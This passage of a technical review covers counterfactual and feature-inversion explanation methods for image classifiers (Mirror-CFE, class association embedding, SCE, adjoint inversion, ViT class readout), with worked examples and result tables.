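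The formula printed in the paper divides by $|w|$ only once, presumably a misprint, since the text describes a true reflection. In this example, implementing it as printed would move the point too far, to $(-10,-15)$, with a score of −90.

The negative values in the example are a problem because a standard ResNet applies a ReLU just before the pooling, so no photograph can produce negative pooled activations. The researchers plotted reflected features in two dimensions and found them inside the target class's cluster, but such a plot can't show whether every coordinate has a value a photograph could produce.

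With more than two classes, a third class may have the highest logit at the reflected point. A numerical search then starts from that point to find features that swap the logits of $s$ and $t$ while leaving the others unchanged. The main experiments used only pairs of classes. The multi-class version flipped the predicted class for about as many pictures as the two-class version, but its images were somewhat less realistic.

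### Training the decoder to preserve distances

Mirror-CFE freezes the classifier and trains a decoder on both real and edited features. Several losses train the decoder to reconstruct real images, to produce realistic ones, and to make each decoded image yield the intended features and class probabilities when it is fed back into the classifier.

A further loss concerns distances. The researchers first tried penalising any difference between the original picture and the counterfactual. The decoder then learned to produce adversarial examples. They replaced this penalty with a rule about ratios, the triangulation loss. For an edited picture $x_k$ with features $\mathbf{h}_k$, the original $x_s$ and any real picture $x_t$ of the target class, it asks that

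$$\frac{|x_k - x_t|}{|x_s - x_k|} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_k - \mathbf{h}_t\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_k\rVert}$$

to within 20%. If the edited features lie 4 units from the original and 6 from a real target picture, the decoded image should differ 1.5 times as much from that target picture as from the original. Before the boundary, real pictures of the source class take the place of $x_t$.

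The loss made little measurable difference. For reflected features on Fashion-MNIST, removing it raised the share of flipped pictures from 94.9% to 97.1% and lowered the share that stayed flipped after blurring from 96.0% to 92.1%. Closeness and realism barely changed. These results don't include a direct test of the distance ratios, so it is unclear how well the decoder preserves them.

Pooled features also lack fine detail, and early results on larger pictures were blurred. Mirror-CFE therefore passes information from the classifier's earlier layers to the decoder, editing it only inside a mask made from the CAMs of both classes. With this arrangement, 94% of CelebA-HQ portraits flipped. Without the mask, 78% flipped, and the changes spread over the whole image. When the information from the earlier layers was left unedited, only 3% flipped, because the decoder mostly copied the original.

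The reflection shifts each channel's average by adding the same amount to every cell of the grid, so it contains no information about where a change belongs. The mask and the decoder determine where changes appear. If the decoded mouth opens and the background stays still, this is therefore not independent evidence that the boundary depends on the mouth.

### Reading the steps

The sequences show changes that people can often name. A T-shirt grows sleeves as it becomes a pullover. Sneakers change a lot before they become ankle boots, while coats and shirts hardly differ. The size of the nucleus and the amount of surrounding cytoplasm change between two kinds of blood cell.

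For misclassified pictures, the researchers move the features from the predicted class towards the correct one. In a handwritten 4 the network mistook for a 9, the top bends upwards at about $k=0.8$, and confidence in "4" rises sharply. A coat the network mistook for a shirt loses its checked pattern. Many shirts in the dataset have checks, so the pattern is a plausible cause of the error.

Every feature moves in a fixed proportion from the first step to the last, so the head gives no feature priority. If the sleeves appear before the collar changes, the order comes from how the decoder turns features into pictures. The formula therefore doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that early changes in a sequence are the most critical and later ones merely "good to have".

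The first counterfactual that flips the classifier's prediction also doesn't always look visibly different. On Fashion-MNIST, the researchers judged it adversarial in two of the three displayed examples, all but the T-shirt. The displayed blood cell had the same problem. In these cases, visible changes appeared only after the prediction had already flipped.

The intended and actual confidence in the target class differed by less than 3 percentage points on average. The labels on the steps are therefore accurate, but the decoder was trained to match them.

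### Results on four datasets

The classifiers were ResNet-18 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-50 for Blood-MNIST (microscope pictures of blood cells) and CelebA-HQ (telling slightly open mouths from closed ones). The table compares Mirror-CFE with C3LT, the strongest competing method overall, which searches for counterfactuals inside a pretrained image generator. Pixel distance measures how far the counterfactual is from the original. FID again measures realism and can be compared only within a dataset.

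| Data | Method | Pixel distance | FID | Flipped | Flipped after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C3LT | 0.17 | 8.95 | 100% | 79% |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.16 | 3.25 | 100% | 99% |
| | Mirror-CFE, reflection | 0.26 | 3.20 | 100% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | C3LT | 0.32 | 11.55 | 100% | 87% |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.12 | 2.80 | 99% | 99% |
| | Mirror-CFE, reflection | 0.25 | 4.40 | 99% | 96% |
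| Blood-MNIST | C3LT | 0.16 | 96.0 | 99% | 99% |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.05 | 86.0 | 99% | 99% |
| | Mirror-CFE, reflection | 0.14 | 132.9 | 99% | 98% |
| CelebA-HQ | C3LT | 0.21 | 35.3 | 100% | 81% |
| | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.08 | 8.78 | 94% | 87% |
| | Mirror-CFE, reflection | 0.08 | 8.97 | 94% | 89% |

Mirror-CFE's first flips are closer to the original and more realistic than C3LT's on all four datasets. Its reflections are less realistic on blood cells. C3LT flips more of the portraits but often changes the person's identity. The paper reports 99% for reflections on Fashion-MNIST, but 94.9% elsewhere for what appears to be the same setting.

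An altered image's closeness to the original means little if the classifier's prediction doesn't flip. Two older methods, REVISE and CEM, flipped the prediction for only 2% and 3% of the MNIST digits. REVISE still had the smallest pixel distance (0.08) and the best FID (1.96), because it changed the images so little. ExpGAN, another method in the comparison, flipped nearly all images in the two small datasets but only 60% of blood cells, and its images often no longer resembled the originals.

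Blurring is a weak test for adversarial changes, which it is supposed to expose by removing fine noise. On blood cells, 99% of the flips produced by PGD, an ordinary adversarial attack, remained after blurring. So did 99% of Mirror-CFE's first flips on Fashion-MNIST and Blood-MNIST, even though the researchers called several of the displayed ones adversarial.

The choice of classes probably helped as well, because the digits in each pair look alike (3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 6). *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) tested five other methods on every possible target class. One of them, PIECE, turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. PIECE reached at least one target class for 79% of MNIST digits, but it succeeded in only 27% of all attempts. Mirror-CFE can always compute a reflection, so it would not fail in the same way, but its decoder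 might do worse on pairs that lie far apart.

### Class association embedding

Mirror-CFE works on one pair of classes and one picture at a time. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) aim to map all classes at once in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*. They train an encoder that splits each picture into two codes. The class code has eight numbers and is meant to hold whatever distinguishes the classes. The individual code is meant to hold the rest, such as the outline of a face or the anatomy in a scan.

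Training relies on swapping:

1. The encoder splits two pictures from different classes into their codes.
2. The two pictures exchange class codes, and a decoder turns each new combination into an image.
3. A discriminator checks that each image looks real and belongs to the class whose code it received.
4. The encoder splits the new images again, the class codes change back, and the decoder has to recover the original pictures.

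If an individual code still contained signs of its old class, the mixed image would show features of both classes and tend to fail the third step. Over many pairs, this should push class information into the small code. The individual code's size does not help keep class information out of it, because it has 256×64×64 numbers, about five times as many as the image.

Xie and colleagues tested the codes on retinal scans with four classes, two sets of brain scans, chest X-rays, and faces labelled by gender. The closest competing method, ICAM-reg, also learns a separate code for class. The table first shows how accurately a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, predicts the class of test images from the class code alone. It then shows how often a ResNet-50, the classifier under study, assigns the new class after a swap.

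| Data | Class from code, Xie and colleagues | Class from code, ICAM-reg | Successful swaps, Xie and colleagues | Successful swaps, ICAM-reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 95.6% | 59.6% | 92.3% | 60.0% |
| Brain scans, set 1 | 97.0% | 84.3% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Brain scans, set 2 | 97.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 15.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 90.9% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 38.0% |
| Faces | 96.4% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 82.2% |

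The new codes predict the class better on every dataset, although on chest X-rays and the second set of brain scans the advantage is about as large as the variation between test runs. The methods differ more clearly when codes are swapped between pictures. On the second set of brain scans, ICAM-reg's code predicts the class almost as well as the new codes do, but moving it to another picture rarely changes the classifier's output, so a code can contain information about the class without controlling the image the decoder produces.

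One picks two points in the space of class codes and decodes points along the line between them, using the same picture's individual code throughout. On the retinal scans, signs of disease appeared gradually and the classifier's confidence rose with them. The researchers also created 2,000 new codes per class by blending existing ones. Between 93% and 98% of the decoded scans received the intended label, so the regions between known examples are usable too. Codes for eyes with drusen, small deposits under the retina, lay beside the path from healthy eyes to eyes with abnormal blood vessel growth. This fits medical knowledge, because drusen can lead to such growth.

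It is less clear whether the map describes the classifier. Unlike Mirror-CFE, the method does not use the classifier's activations or weights. It needs only pictures with class labels, and the discriminator may learn the classes by itself, although the classifier can replace it in that role. Two networks that assign the same labels for different reasons could therefore produce similar maps. The agreement with medical knowledge shows that the codes capture the disease, but the classifier could still be relying on a scanner artefact.

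### What a flipped prediction proves

If the classifier assigns a decoded picture to the target class, the changes in that picture are together enough to change the classification, given everything that stayed the same. The changed features may not be the ones the classifier used to classify the original picture.

The reflection with $w=(3,4)$ shows why. In the original picture, the first feature contributed 6 of the 10 points for class $s$, and the second contributed 4. The reflection removes 7.2 points through the first feature and 12.8 through the second. The larger change comes through the feature that contributed less, because the weights, not the picture's contents, determine how the change is divided between the features. For a given pair of classes, every picture's features move along the same line, and only the distance differs. A feature with a value of zero, which contributed nothing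 to the original prediction, moves as well.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to judge the brightness of a small square. The background's brightness usually matched the square's in the training pictures, and the network learned to rely on the background. DiME, an earlier method based on a diffusion model, changed the network's answer on 32% of the pictures. It scored zero on a measure of how often the counterfactuals changed the background, the feature that drove the network's decisions. Only 28% of the successful counterfactuals also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate the first, so most depended on quirks of the first network's weights.

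Their own method, SCE, searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier and blocks changes it has already used, so it can find several counterfactuals for one picture. It flipped all the pictures of squares, usually by changing the background, and 96% of the flips carried over to the second network. For a classifier of blond hair, it found that the label could be removed by darkening the hair or by making the face look more masculine, for example by adding a beard. A user who saw only the darker hair would conclude that the classifier works as intended.

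Several traits may also change at once. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) describe a jay that an existing method turned into a bulbul, another bird. The edit altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. They therefore allow changes only inside a chosen region. Editing the head alone flipped the prediction, and so did editing the body alone, so neither edit was necessary. A region can still contain several traits, such as the colour and the shape of the beak.

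The cat and dog example shows the same problem in features. The photograph has an ear activation of 1 and a muzzle activation of 2, and its dog logit is 2 higher than its cat logit. Reflection reverses this gap by raising the ear activation to 1.64 and lowering the muzzle activation to 1.52. Raising the ear activation alone to 2, or lowering the muzzle activation alone to 0.67, would also reverse it. None of these edits changes the grass channel.

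Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, make such single-trait edits systematically. For a direction $v$ that stands for one trait, they replace the reflection with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - 2\,\frac{w\cdot\mathbf{h}}{w\cdot v}\,v$$

This reverses the score (with $b=0$) by moving along $v$ alone. If $v$ has little influence on the decision, $w\cdot v$ is close to zero and the edit becomes very large, which may push the features outside the decoder's training range. The method also replaces the classifier with a linear approximation in another network's feature space, so the boundary it uses is only as accurate as that approximation. On a version of the squares task, 17.5% of attempts produced a flip that a second network confirmed. The rate for SCE was 36% on the same version, far below its result in the earlier paper, so such rates depend heavily on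 the setup.

Changing one trait also conflicts with another common requirement. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) treats a counterfactual as faithful only if it looks realistic, if similar images get the same new label, and if the change runs nearly perpendicular to the boundary. In the cat and dog example, reflection meets the last condition perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1, but it mixes the traits. Changing a single trait is easier to interpret but lowers the similarity to 0.8 for the ears and 0.6 for the muzzle.

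Even a clean edit of one trait depends on a decoder, which may add other changes that nobody notices. Making the change in the real world avoids this problem. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), many counterfactuals that turned "young" faces into "old" ones had a frown. The researchers photographed one person without a frown and then with one, and the classifier's answer changed from young to old. The frown is the likely cause because no image generator was involved, although the two photographs may differ in other ways. Testing whether the classifier relied on frowns when it labelled other people old would require removing the frown from their photographs.

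## Rendering the evidence for one class with the classifier's own weights

To reduce how much a trained decoder contributes to the picture, one can carry the activations back to the pixels through the classifier's own layers and combine the results with its class weights. Guided feature inversion, an earlier method, used the classifier in a similar way but produced only a heatmap.

### Guided feature inversion

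Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, started from the usual search for an image whose activations match those of the original. They allowed only images that mix the photograph $x$ with a blurred copy $\tilde{x}$. A mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, sets the proportions at each pixel:

$$\Phi(m) = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \tilde{x}$$

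The search minimises $\lVert g(\Phi(m)) - g(x)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\bar{m}$, where $g$ gives the activations of the last pooling layer and $\bar{m}$ is the mean of the mask. The first term keeps the parts of the image that affect those activations sharp, and the second keeps the mask small. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the mask covers both animals.

A second search brings in the class. It starts from the first mask and minimises

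$$-p_c(\Phi(m)) + \lambda\, p_c(\Phi(1-m)) + \beta\,\bar{m}$$

The classifier should give class $c$ a high probability for the picture that keeps the masked region sharp and a low probability for the picture that blurs it. Although the classifier gave "African elephant" 95.3% and "zebra" only 0.2%, the search found the right animal for each label, marking mainly the head, ears and trunk of the elephant and the body of the zebra.

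An unconstrained mask could become an adversarial pattern, so Du and colleagues build the mask from the channels of a late layer, $m = \sum_k \omega_k A^k$ with $\omega_k \ge 0$, and then rescale and enlarge it. The method is close to Grad-CAM but finds the weights by a search, which takes about eight seconds per image on VGG-19. Boxes drawn around the highlighted area were wrong for 38.2% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 48.1% for CAM. In a test of whether the map's highest point falls on an object of the requested class, the method scored 54.7% and Grad-CAM 55.0%.

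The second search uses probabilities, so blurring the elephant raises the score for "zebra" even if it adds no evidence of a zebra. The result is still a single heatmap, and the non-negative weights leave out channels that count against the class.

### Sending one channel back to the pixels

Shu's adjoint inversion makes a separate image for every channel and keeps the signs of the class weights. For a given photograph, it takes the map $A^k$ of one last-layer channel, sets all other channels to zero, and sends the result backwards through the derivatives of the frozen network. Without any correction, this gives

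$$\Big(\frac{\partial A^k}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} A^k = \nabla_x\, \tfrac12 \lVert A^k\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the direction in which changing the pixels would most increase the channel's overall response. The transposed derivative on the left is called the adjoint. The backward pass is the same as for a gradient saliency map, but it starts from a channel instead of a logit.

These raw gradients look noisy. One reason is that many layers shrink the grid by skipping positions, so the backward pass has to fill the gaps with zeros, which can leave a regular pattern. Shu therefore inserts small correctors between the stages of the network and after the final step to pixels. Each one rescales every channel $v$ of the backward signal, using its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

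$$v' = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Training adjusts only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, while $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A corrector applies the same scale and shift across a whole channel, so it can't add shapes, and all spatial detail has to come through the network's derivatives.

To train the correctors, Shu weights the finished channel images $V_k$ by how active each channel is and compares their sum with the photograph:

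$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x - \sum_k E_k V_k \Big\rVert_1, \qquad E_k = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,|A^k|}{\sum_j \mathrm{mean}\,|A^j|}$$

Training takes 10,000 steps, with eight randomly drawn channels per step, and uses neither class labels nor an image generator. The class enters only afterwards, when the classifier's weights replace the activity weights:

$$\hat{x}^{(c)} = \sum_k w^c_k V_k$$

The same channel images serve for every class.

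The formula resembles the one for the logit, but the last corrector gives nearly all channel images similar contrast, however active the channel was. In the cat and dog example, the ear channel contributes −1 × 1 = −1 to the dog logit and the muzzle channel contributes 2 × 2 = 4. In the class picture, their images have weights of −1 and 2, so the ears count for half as much as the muzzle instead of a quarter. Unlike a CAM, the picture is therefore not an exact breakdown of the logit.

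In the follow-up paper *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) compared two ways of weighting the channel images for 444 photographs of pets. The animal received 56.6% of the picture's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) when the weights were the class gradient multiplied by the activation, and 66.1% when they were the gradient alone. Some of the focus on the object thus comes from ignoring how active the channels are.

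### Reconstruction quality

Shu first tested how well the activity-weighted sum reproduces the photograph. The table shows the ImageNet results. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. A lower LPIPS distance means a closer match.

| Method | SSIM, ResNet-50 | LPIPS, ResNet-50 | SSIM, ConvNeXt | LPIPS, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint inversion | 0.417 | 0.430 | 0.432 | 0.535 |
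| Trained decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox | 0.159 | 0.893 | 0.120 | 0.890 |
| Search over pixels | 0.075 | 0.990 | 0.087 | 1.045 |
| Raw gradients | 0.048 | 1.095 | 0.037 | 1.088 |

For small images, whether the trained decoder or adjoint inversion scores higher depends on the size at which their outputs are compared. Shu enlarged CIFAR-100 photographs from 32 to 224 pixels a side and decoded them from a ResNet-18. At 224 pixels, the trained decoder had the higher SSIM, 0.603 against 0.329 for adjoint inversion. When Shu shrank the same outputs to 32 pixels, adjoint inversion scored higher, 0.444 against 0.275.

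The methods also use different information. The trained decoder receives only the last layer's activations. Adjoint inversion also uses the derivatives of every earlier layer, which depend on the photograph. The derivative of a ReLU, for example, shows at which positions its input was positive. A good reconstruction from adjoint inversion therefore doesn't show that the last layer contains the reconstructed details.

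Shu's follow-up gives an extreme example, a function that returns only the length of a vector. For the input (3, 4) the length is 5, as it is for (4, 3) and (5, 0), so the output doesn't determine the direction. But the derivative at (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the activation, 5, gives back (3, 4). The backward pass recovers the whole input from a single number because the derivative, which is computed from the input, already contains the direction.

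### The same scene in every channel

Most people would expect a deep channel to show one part or pattern. In Shu's images, single channels instead show the whole scene, including the background, and differ in texture, colour and emphasis. Shu calls this "holographic" and describes each channel image as a multiple of a shared scene $B$ plus a remainder of its own:

$$V_k = C_k B + \delta_k$$

On average, the shared scene accounted for 77.4% of the energy of the channel images for bird photographs with ConvNeXt, and 95.9% for pets with ResNet-50. In control sets, made for example by scrambling the images or mixing channels from different photographs, the highest shares were 15.2% and 19.7%.

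The training may produce much of this similarity. The loss compares the photograph with a mixture of only eight channel images at a time, which pushes each of them towards the photograph. Training the correctors raised the SSIM of the bird reconstructions from 0.014 to 0.378. When Shu added a weak penalty for spreading energy widely, the channel images became more concentrated and SSIM on the birds rose to 0.472, so a good reconstruction doesn't require every channel to show the whole scene equally.

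In a follow-up, Shu tested whether different channels carry the same information about the background, without making any pictures. Shu blended a faint texture into the background of 1,024 bird photographs, left the bird's pixels unchanged, and recorded how the channels of a ResNet-18 responded. Shu then divided the channels into four fixed blocks and summarised the response in 16 numbers, once from a single block and once from all the other channels. If the channels share information about the background, the two summaries should agree better when they come from the same photograph than when they come from two photographs with the same texture.

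They did for all four blocks. The advantage in cosine similarity was 0.56 to 0.60 in the third of the network's four stages and about 0.40 to 0.42 at the start of the fourth. The 16 numbers captured 42% of the response's energy in the third stage and 14% at the start of the fourth. Separate groups of channels therefore share some background information, but this is a much weaker finding than the claim that each channel holds the whole scene.

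### Cancellation in the signed sum

The class picture is a sum of channel images, some with positive weights and some with negative weights. Shu split it into its positive and negative parts and measured the share of each part's energy that fell on the object. For bird photographs with ConvNeXt, the share was 42.5% for each part but 72.2% for their sum. The objects in the test photographs covered roughly 40% to 55% of the area, so neither part was concentrated on the bird. Shu found that adding the parts raised the share with all four CNNs, on both birds and pets, but not with a vision transformer.

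Putting the formula for the channel images into the one for the class picture suggests an explanation:

$$\hat{x}^{(c)} = B\sum_k w^c_k C_k + \sum_k w^c_k \delta_k$$

If the first sum is close to zero, the shared scene nearly disappears and mostly the differences between channels remain. Suppose two channels have the images $B + d_1$ and $B + d_2$, with weights of 1.0 and −0.9. Their weighted sum is $0.1B + d_1 - 0.9d_2$, which contains a tenth of the shared scene. The table shows this sum for a picture with two object cells and two background cells, where $B = (1, 1, 1, 1)$, $d_1 = (0.5, -0.5, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$.

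| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Background 1 | Background 2 | Energy on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × first image | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| −0.9 × second image | −0.45 | −1.35 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 56% |
| Sum | 1.05 | −0.85 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99% |

The sum highlights the object only because the two channels differ there. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ lay in the background cells instead, the same weights would put 99% of the energy on the background. A class picture could therefore reveal that a classifier relies on the background.

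The share of energy on the object can rise even when nothing cancels, as Shu points out in the follow-up. For example, the images (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first cell is the object, each have half their energy on the object. Their sum, (2, 1, 1), has two-thirds of its energy there, although the background values have not cancelled. To tell whether cancellation occurred, one has to measure the object and the background separately.

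Adding the same amount to every class's weights changes class pictures, as it does CAMs, but not the probabilities. If we add 0.9 to the second channel's weight for every class, the weights in the example become 1.0 and 0, and the class picture shows the full scene again. Subtracting one class's picture from another's solves this too.

### Testing the pictures by removing pixels and channels

Shu turned the class pictures into heatmaps by taking the magnitude of each pixel, and compared them with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on ConvNeXt. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the class probability, so a lower average is better. On bird photographs, adjoint inversion scored 0.164 and the best CAM method scored 0.409. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so higher is better, and the scores were 0.762 and 0.628. Adjoint inversion also did better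 in both tests on pets.

The highest point of the method's heatmap fell on the bird in 88.8% of cases, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM++. But the heatmap's overlap with the whole bird was 0.319, compared with 0.576 for Score-CAM, because the class pictures emphasise edges and small details. Removing scattered edge pixels may disrupt a classifier more than removing the same number of pixels from a smooth area, which could explain part of the method's advantage in the deletion test.

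In another experiment, Shu outlined the tail of one Birman cat and ranked the last-layer channels by how much of the energy in their images fell inside the outline. Shu then used this ranking to remove channels for all test photographs of Birmans. The table shows the average probability the classifier gave to "Birman".

| Channels removed | Most tail energy first | Random order | Least tail energy first |
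|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The channel images evidently contain some information about which channels matter, and a ranking from a single photograph works for other photographs of the same breed. The result doesn't show that these channels detect tails. To test that, one could rank channels by another part of the body, or check whether removing the "tail" channels harms the classification of breeds without a distinctive tail. Ranking channels by where they are active in the last layer would show whether the inversion adds anything.

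Shu also removed 90% of ConvNeXt's last-layer channels and trained a new linear head on the rest. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%, even when Shu chose which channels to keep at random. With 2% of the channels, random choice gave 80.7%, and a rule that favours strong channels with dissimilar responses gave 82.2%. Class information is highly redundant in this layer. But because each test used a new head, the experiment can't show how the original head combines the channels.

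### From sensitivities to estimated activations

A backward pass measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and these sensitivities can differ greatly from the input. Suppose a layer doubles one number and halves another, so that (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The backward pass multiplies by the same factors again and gives (4, 0.25). Recovering the input would require dividing by them.

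Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, addresses this by replacing the simple correctors with matrices. For each selected layer, a regression on a set of calibration images finds the matrix that best predicts the layer's real activations $H$ from the backward signal $R$:

$$G = S_{HR}\,(S_{RR} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $S_{HR}$ contains the average products of activations and backward signals, and $S_{RR}$ contains the average products of the backward signals with themselves. The term $\lambda$ keeps $G$ from becoming too large. In the example, $G$ would multiply the first number by about 1/4 and the second by about 4. A second regression corrects part of the remaining error. These steps have exact solutions, so the method needs no iterative training.

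In a separate experiment, Shu changes the internal features and measures the margin of the predicted class. Intervening on the features with the largest positive contributions lowered the margin more than intervening on random features in all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size. This supports the way Shu selected the features, but it doesn't test the resulting pictures, because the result would be the same whatever they looked like. Shu doesn't put the pictures back into the classifier as evidence.

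Shu's follow-up tests the inversion more directly. On 444 pet photographs, Shu ranked small pixel changes by their predicted effect on the class margin, once using the inversion and once using the classifier's ordinary gradients. The gradients, weighted by how pixels usually vary together, gave a rank correlation of 0.994, while the regression-based inversion gave 0.014, no better than chance. An inversion can therefore estimate what an earlier layer contained but fail to predict what would change the decision.

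For this reason, the follow-up uses inversion only to find hypotheses and tests them with gradients and interventions on new images. Shu subtracted what all the channel images had in common, then used the pictures to select channels linked to particular image regions. Restoring these channels affected the class margin slightly more than restoring equally strong random ones. But predictions of the direction and size of the effects correlated with the measured values at only 0.05 on average.

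### Measuring cancellation directly

With a linear head, one can measure cancellation without making a picture. A small change to the photograph alters the pooled activation of channel $k$ by $\Delta F^k$ and therefore alters the logit by $\sum_k w^c_k\,\Delta F^k$. If $P$ is the part of this sum from channels with positive weights and $N$ the part from channels with negative weights, then

$$R = \frac{(P+N)^2}{P^2+N^2}$$

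is below 1 when the two parts cancel and above 1 when they reinforce each other. For the shared scene in the example above, $P = 1$ and $N = -0.9$, so $R = 0.01/1.81$, or about 0.006.

Shu measured this ratio for a ResNet-18 on the same 444 pet photographs. For each photograph, Shu made four small changes to the background and four to the animal, and summed the squares in the formula over each set of four. The average ratio was 0.906 for the background and 1.089 for the animal, and neither 95% confidence interval included 1. The direction agrees with the class pictures, but the background cancellation is slight, and 178 of the 444 photographs didn't show it.

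The signs of the weights matter: when Shu divided the same channels at random into groups of the same sizes, the background ratio was 0.79 higher on average. But when all 512 channels are compared with one another, the equivalent ratio is 9.26, whereas random signs would give an average of 1. Most background effects therefore add up within the positive and negative groups, and cancellation between the groups removes only some of the total.

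Cancellation also isn't necessarily a learned defence against distracting backgrounds. In a vision transformer, Shu compared the effects that reach the output along different paths, such as through attention layers or around them. For changes based on background textures, a ratio of 0.284 indicated strong cancellation. But the ratio was nearly the same for random changes, at 0.277, so the network doesn't cancel background textures in particular. In Swin-T, another transformer, the effects of background textures reinforced each other slightly, with a ratio of 1.113.

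A class picture of a blurred photograph can suggest the wrong explanation for a visible background. In Shu's direct measurements on pets, the strongest blur reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 25.9% and the background ratio from 0.906 to 0.619, so the two groups cancelled more. The background still had a larger effect on the logit because each group's response grew by more than the extra cancellation removed. In the first paper, Shu saw the background return in class pictures of corrupted photographs and took this as a sign that cancellation had broken down. The two papers used different networks and photographs, so that explanation could still hold in the first, but the pictures can't confirm it.

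Whether the shared content cancels can depend on the inversion method. Shu computed a similar ratio for the main component shared by the channel images on the pet photographs. It was 0.50 for adjoint inversion, which indicates cancellation, and 33.9 for the regression-based method, which indicates strong reinforcement. Across individual photographs, the adjoint pictures were also almost uncorrelated with the directly measured background ratio.

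### Units that change roles between classes

If some units counteract the effect of the background, weakening their response should increase that effect. Shu tested this in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using pairs of photographs, one with its original background and the other with a faint texture added. Shu reduced the selected units' response to the texture by 10%, left their response to the original photograph unchanged, and measured how much the texture then changed the margin between two classes.

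Shu first grouped units with neighbouring index numbers, but weakening the group that should have counteracted the background had no clear effect. Shu then chose scattered units by their estimated effects on 512 development images. Weakening these units produced the predicted increase, which appeared again on 264 photographs not used to select them.

The most informative test used two groups of 384 units from a layer of 3,072. Shu selected group A for its effect on the margin between American coot and brambling, and group B for its effect on the margin between black swan and ruffed grouse. For each group, Shu read both margins from the same run of the network. The table shows the change in the texture's average effect on the 264 new photographs, in hundred-thousandths of a logit.

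| Weakened units | Coot versus brambling | Swan versus grouse |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +19.3 | −10.9 |
| Group B | −7.6 | +40.5 |

Weakening group A made the background matter more for the first pair of classes and less for the second, while weakening group B did the reverse. Each group therefore counteracts the background for one pair and strengthens its effect for the other, so describing its units as "background-suppressing" requires naming the classes being compared.

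These are averages of very small effects. Only 97 of the 264 photographs showed both changes for group A, and only 115 for group B, so the averages don't show what the units do in any particular photograph.

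## Reading the patches of a vision transformer as class scores

Most of the decoders described so far contain a part trained or fitted to produce pictures. A vision transformer can be decoded without such a part, because its internal vectors have the same length as the classifier's weight vector for each class. The dot product of a patch's vector and a class's weight vector gives that patch a score for the class. The scores form a grid of numbers rather than a picture, so no generative prior can fill in missing detail. Using another class's weights gives a different grid. Recent work shows, however, that in some accurate networks the background patches score higher than the patches on the object.

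### Patch tokens, the class token and the head

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, turns a 224×224-pixel picture into 196 patch tokens, one for each square of 16×16 pixels. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers that also encodes the square's position. The model adds another vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture and gets all its information about the picture from the patch tokens.

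The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, where every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both layers add their output to the token instead of replacing it. After the last block, the head multiplies the class token by the weight vector $w^c$ of each class to get the logits. Class readout applies the same head to the token $x_i^{(b)}$ of patch $i$ after block $b$ (leaving out a constant):

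$$s_c(i,b) = w^c \cdot x_i^{(b)}$$

If the network normalises the class token before the head, one has to normalise the patch tokens the same way.

The method comes from language models, where it has been known as the logit lens since 2020. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as showing what the model would predict if it had to answer at a given layer. A language model uses its output matrix to predict a word from the token at any position, so it is natural to read any token with that matrix. An image classifier usually applies its head only to the class token, and only after the last block, so its training never directly requires the head to give sensible class scores for a patch token.

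For the same reason, the patch scores, unlike the cells of a CAM, don't add up to the logit. Some transformers avoid this by design. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images, computes its prediction only from the final patch tokens, so their scores are part of the decision. But attention has still mixed the tokens, so a token in one place may carry information from another.

### How class information builds up

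In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) introduced class readout as a way to study image classifiers. They tested seven transformers, mostly on five validation photographs from each class of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. For each token, they ranked all the classes by score and recorded the correct class's rank.

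In the last block of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for 67% of patch tokens. The figure was 61% for ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and 73% for the deeper ViT-L/16. It was lowest, at 52%, for a network that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. Of the seven networks, only this one applies the head to patch tokens during training, but it applies the head to their average, so individual patches don't have to give the correct class.

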